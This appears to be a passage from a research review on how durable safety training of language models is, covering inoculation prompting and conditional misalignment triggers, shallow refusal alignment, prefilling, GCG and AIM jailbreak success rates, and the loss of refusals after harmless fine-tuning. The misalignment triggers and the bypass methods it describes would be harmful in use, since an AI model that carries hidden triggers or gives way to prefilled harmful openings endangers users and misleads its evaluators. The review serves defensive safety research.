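Inoculation makes a trait less common without the prompt, but the model can still produce it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The test questions used the same distinctive answer format as the training data. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation largely suppressed this in nine of ten models when there was no system prompt.

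Those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt was restored, and fairly often when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. Still, a test with no system prompt would have missed most of the problem.

Training on the model's own answers reduced misalignment in another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that requested them. When Dubiński and colleagues restored that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, but 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own answers, the model also stopped giving misaligned answers under prompts that were harmless or had the opposite meaning.

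A prompt worded differently from the training prompt can bring a trait back if the model processes the two similarly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal activity predicted this better than similarity in the text. The finding is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tied misbehaviour to a special "quarantine" token, but a system prompt that mentioned "quarantine mode" could bring the misbehaviour back without the token.

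*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of triggers by adding clean examples. The prompts in these examples are neutral, unrelated to the trait or opposed to it, so the model is also trained to behave well under prompts that might otherwise become triggers. A developer who wants safety to carry over to new prompts could similarly train refusals with several prompts and with none.

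Inoculation also suggests that a model trained with a safety prompt could refuse less often without that prompt than a model trained on the same refusals with no prompt. If the prompt already makes refusals likely, it leaves less for SFT to change. The experiments with magic tokens do not test this, because the tokens had no meaning before training.

### Three conditions for a safety test

An evaluation of a model trained with a safety prompt has to report results in at least three conditions:

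- **With the training prompt**, to measure the model in its intended setting.
- **With no system prompt**, to measure what remains if a user or developer removes it.
- **With an unrelated system prompt**, to check whether other instructions change the result.

The third condition is necessary because having no prompt is not always the worst case. Si and colleagues' model scored about three points lower with a random token than with no system prompt. Researchers also need to test the starting model in the same conditions, since a safety prompt can change how a model behaves even if it has never trained with that prompt. They should report attack success and over-refusal separately, because a combined score can hide whether the model became more harmful or just less helpful.

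Among the safety-training studies discussed here, only Si and colleagues' study of magic tokens and Lyu and colleagues' comparison of prompt templates clearly cover all three conditions. *BabelSafe* (2026) covers two for a safety classifier that can be given a written policy. The classifier caught 49% of harmful responses with the policy and 38% without it, while its performance on harmful requests changed much less. Dubiński and colleagues cover all three for inoculation prompting, where the training data teaches misbehaviour instead of safety.

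Even testing under three conditions can miss a trigger that comes from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20% of the data. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without a system prompt, but 22.3% of the time with a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings. A developer who knows what was in the training data should therefore also test prompts that resemble its unsafe examples, even if those prompts look harmless.

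## Does safety learned by supervised fine-tuning survive attacks and further training?

A model's safety can depend on the first words of its answer as well as on its system prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation both tend to change those first words most, so attacks that get the model past them often succeed. Later fine-tuning can undo the change, even with harmless data. Better SFT data helps against some attacks, but in recent experiments with small models, the most durable safety came from training before SFT.

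### A few words deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call safety alignment shallow if it changes a base model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of an answer. They tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

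Such openings make even a base model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The model learned in pretraining how text usually continues after a refusal, so it can do well on ordinary safety tests even if safety training only makes these openings likely.

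The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer's probability drops from 0.45 to 0.0009. But if anything gets the model to produce the first token, it still completes the answer with probability 0.9. Prefilling attacks, which supply the start of a harmful answer, succeeded against the Llama 2 chat model 42.1% of the time with 5 tokens and 57.0% with 40.

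That model had been through RLHF, so preference training did not prevent the problem. Qi and colleagues suggest how the problem arises at each stage of training. People who write SFT examples have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so the reward model has little to penalise. DPO allows the same shortcut because its loss depends on the probability of the whole rejected answer, which can be reduced by lowering the probability of the first token alone.

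### Refusing after a bad start

SFT data can include the missing cases, as the data for DOOR did. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained on harmless Alpaca requests with the chat model's own answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

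The table shows attack success in percent. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other sets of harmful requests, and the last two rows come from an attack that varies how the model samples its words.

| Attack | Original chat model | After training on recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
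| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

This is a large gain from 256 safety examples, and maths and knowledge scores barely changed. The gain shows that SFT can deepen safety a model already has, which is easier than building it from a base model. But the prefilled openings tested were no longer than those in training, and GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. SFT also doesn't reliably stop attacks that adapt to the model, which succeeded 28% to 58% of the time against SGASA's SFT models.

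Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested SFT and DPO against prefilling and found that the same kind of data worked better with SFT. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. How far safety training reaches into an answer therefore depends on more than whether the loss compares two answers.

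### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular task, using data with no harmful requests or refusals. Qi and colleagues measured attack success on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on several such tasks. They also tried a modified SFT loss that limits changes to the first five tokens. All results are percentages.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary SFT | Llama 2 7B Chat, modified SFT | Gemma 7B Instruct, ordinary SFT | Gemma 7B Instruct, modified SFT |
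|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |

Harmless data did real damage to Llama 2 in two of three cases but hardly affected Gemma. The modified loss multiplies each token's ordinary SFT gradient by

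$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t d_t)$$

where $d_t$ is how much likelier the token has become, on a log scale, since fine-tuning began. The weight starts at 1. If a token's probability has tripled, the weight is 0.20 with $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, but 0.95 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting for later ones. The opening therefore stays close to the original while the rest of the answer learns almost normally.

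The modified loss lowered Llama 2's score on the maths task by about four points and had little effect on its other scores. A company that sells fine-tuning could require customers to use the modified loss, but anyone who downloads an open model can use the ordinary loss instead.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more severe losses. They started with models that SFT or DPO had made almost completely safe on HEx-PHI. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, attack success rose as high as 85.7%. Random examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most, or least, with safety, so selecting examples by gradient conflict did not solve the problem.

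The model seems to have kept its ability to refuse after fine-tuning. An internal signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting answers with a fixed refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without any training, and a few safety examples restored refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that, even well into an answer, a model's internal activity can show that the answer is harmful.

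Guo and colleagues trace the weakness to the last layers. For each block of parameters they calculated a sharpness,

$$A = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v \cdot g_i)^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing the $i$-th harmful request. $A$ is roughly the average squared change in those log-probabilities when the parameters move one unit in the most sensitive direction, $v$. In part of the final layer, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised $A$ by a factor of 11.2. The same small step could then move refusals about 3.3 times as far, since $\sqrt{11.2} \approx 3.3$. For answers to science questions, $A$ rose only 1.2 times, and accuracy fell by about 10%.

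LoRA reduced the early loss of safety, but its protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew.

### DPO compared with editing activations

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared DPO with three methods that edit a model's internal activity while it answers. They used the same amount of PKU-SafeRLHF data for each method and tested Qwen 2.5 instruct models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, with no further safety training, and repeated the tests.

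The table gives average percentages across the three models before and after the harmless fine-tuning. AIM and refusal suppression are two known jailbreaks. "Flow" is the strongest of the three editing methods, and the other two hardly changed attack success.

| Method | AIM attacks succeeded | Refusal suppression attacks succeeded | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
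| Flow | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |

DPO was easily the most robust method both before and after, but attack success against it under AIM rose by 41 points, the largest increase of any method.

That increase overstates how fragile DPO's safety was, because the untreated models, which had no DPO, also became much easier to attack. Some of the lost safety was therefore already present before the experiment. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate under AIM was 38.4 points lower for the DPO models than for the untreated models. After fine-tuning, it was still 29.9 points lower, so DPO kept 78% of its advantage. Under refusal suppression, it kept 90%.

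Guan and colleagues also recovered safety without retraining by adding a small classifier that blocks answers it classifies as harmful based on the model's internal activity. On the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter DPO model, this cut the average jailbreak success rate from 50.0% to 4.2% with little increase in over-refusal.

The experiment had no model trained with SFT on the safe answers, so it cannot show whether DPO's safety lasts longer than SFT's.

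### Is there a fair test of SFT against DPO?

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They used SFT or DPO for later, harmless fine-tuning of four finished instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rather than for the original safety training. They analysed 235 models trained with LoRA and similar methods that change few parameters.

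Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The changes varied less after DPO (standard deviation 3.45 points) than after SFT (9.85 points), but the averages differed by less than two points. DPO may therefore be a more predictable way to adapt a safe model, which is a separate question from whether safety taught by DPO survives adaptation better.

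*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) compared ways of protecting safety while adapting models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance. In the models that were already safety-aligned, adding DPO on safety-related preference data left attack success about the same. Mixing the chosen answers from that data into SFT raised attack success by an average of 9.6 percentage points.

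The two methods were trained very differently, so SFT's poor result may not be due to the method itself. DPO training made one pass over 5,000 pairs at a low learning rate, starting from an already adapted model. SFT started again from the instruct model, with a learning rate 40 times higher and up to four times as much legal and financial data. The chosen answers came from HH-RLHF, where Pant had found that many were about as harmful as the rejected ones.

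Guo and colleagues' experiments come closest to a proper test because they cover safety training with both SFT and DPO. They show that neither method guarantees lasting safety, but not which method's safety lasts longer. A decisive comparison would have to start with SFT and DPO models that are equally safe and refuse equally often, because a model that starts safer can lose more safety.

### Safety learned before SFT

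How well safety holds up may depend more on training before SFT than on the choice between SFT and DPO. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and SFT. For each of 185,000 safety and general prompts, the base model wrote a structured document about the user's goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences of answering. It then used the document to write out its reasoning and an answer. A judge removed poor examples, and the model trained on the rest, which came to about 200 million tokens.

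They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 10,000 examples, of which either half or none were safety examples. The table shows the average attack success rate (%) across seven tests.

| Base model | Safety mid-training | Before SFT | After SFT, half safety data | After SFT, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | No | 30.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 |
| | Yes | 8.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 34.1 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
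| | Yes | 6.6 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 25.4 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| | Yes | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The mid-trained models kept nearly all of their safety after SFT with no safety examples, and their general ability stayed high. Similarly, leaving safety prompts and rewards out of reinforcement learning made the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model 13.2 points less safe, but the mid-trained one only 1.4 points less safe.

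These results don't directly show that SFT's safety is less durable, because the ordinary models that received no safety examples in SFT had no earlier safety training and so had little safety to lose. The effect of early safety data also does not always last. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained on data from *Alignment Pretraining* went through SFT without safety examples, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 7.3% when half the SFT data concerned safety.

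The difference between mid-training and SFT is somewhat unclear. When the 4-billion-parameter base model was trained on the same reasoning examples, attack success was 22.8% after SFT and 7.5% after mid-training. Both methods train a model to predict the next token, but mid-training also includes the request's tokens in the loss, and other settings may have differed. A different SFT set-up might therefore achieve some of the same gain.

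### Passing on safety from pretraining

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well safety learned by SFT lasts with and without safety pretraining. The safest model in the study, SafeLM-1.7B, was pretrained on web text rewritten to be safer, refusal dialogues and educational articles about harmful topics. This pretraining made the model much worse at maths. It solved 5.3% of school maths problems, compared with 31.8% for an ordinary model of the same size.

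The researchers therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to more capable base models. They used on-policy distillation, as in OPSA but with SafeLM as the teacher, and compared it with an off-policy version in which the student learned from text that SafeLM wrote. Both versions also included SFT on conversations and safety examples. The baseline models received only this SFT.

Each model was then trained for one pass over GSM8K's school maths problems. Attack success is averaged over four sets of harmful requests, and ability is averaged over four tests taken before the maths training. All figures are percentages.

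| Model | Safety training | Attacks succeeded before maths | Attacks succeeded after maths | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B | Safety pretraining, then SFT | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SFT | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| | Off-policy distillation | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| | On-policy distillation | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| | On-policy distillation | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
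| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| | On-policy distillation | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |

The SFT rows give the most direct evidence on durability, because these models began as ordinary base models. They looked safe after SFT, but a single pass over maths problems raised attack success by 12 to 18 points. The same kind of data raised it by less than two points in Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 chat model. RLHF may have helped that model, but it also had much more safety training overall, and the two studies used different tests.

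The two distilled SmolLM2 models were almost equally safe before the maths training, but their safety differed greatly after it. A safety test run straight after distillation can therefore miss how fragile the result is. One student learned from its own text, which may have let it correct mistakes that never appeared in SafeLM's text. The two models were also trained with different measures of the distance between student and teacher, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap.

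On-policy distillation gave less protection when Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data. With 10% harmful examples, attack success on a separate test was 51.0% for the distilled SmolLM2 and 57.4% for the SFT version. At 20% and above, the two versions scored almost the same. Attack success on SafeLM was only 23.2% at that point, so the students had acquired only part of its resistance. The evaluation did not cover over-refusal.

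### The last data before SFT

A small amount of text at the end of pretraining can affect how long refusals learned through SFT last. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text and another got safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe drafts and criticism of those drafts.

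All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO on general preference data. After SFT, the web and safety copies differed by only about one point on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Preference training that does not target safety can therefore remove much of the refusal behaviour that SFT taught. It seems to have done so to a lesser extent in Olmo 3.

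Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. After training to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the copies were equally good at the task, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

The order of the training text also mattered. DPO lowered refusals on AdvBench by 2.6 points in a model trained on web text and then safety text, but by 12.7 points in a copy trained on the same text in the opposite order.

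The benefit shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of pretraining. It fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 after 4 trillion, though the 9.1 figure includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, so 500 million tokens of safety text would probably do little for them. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The extra refusals that survived DPO may therefore have prevented less harm than you would expect from the refusal rates.
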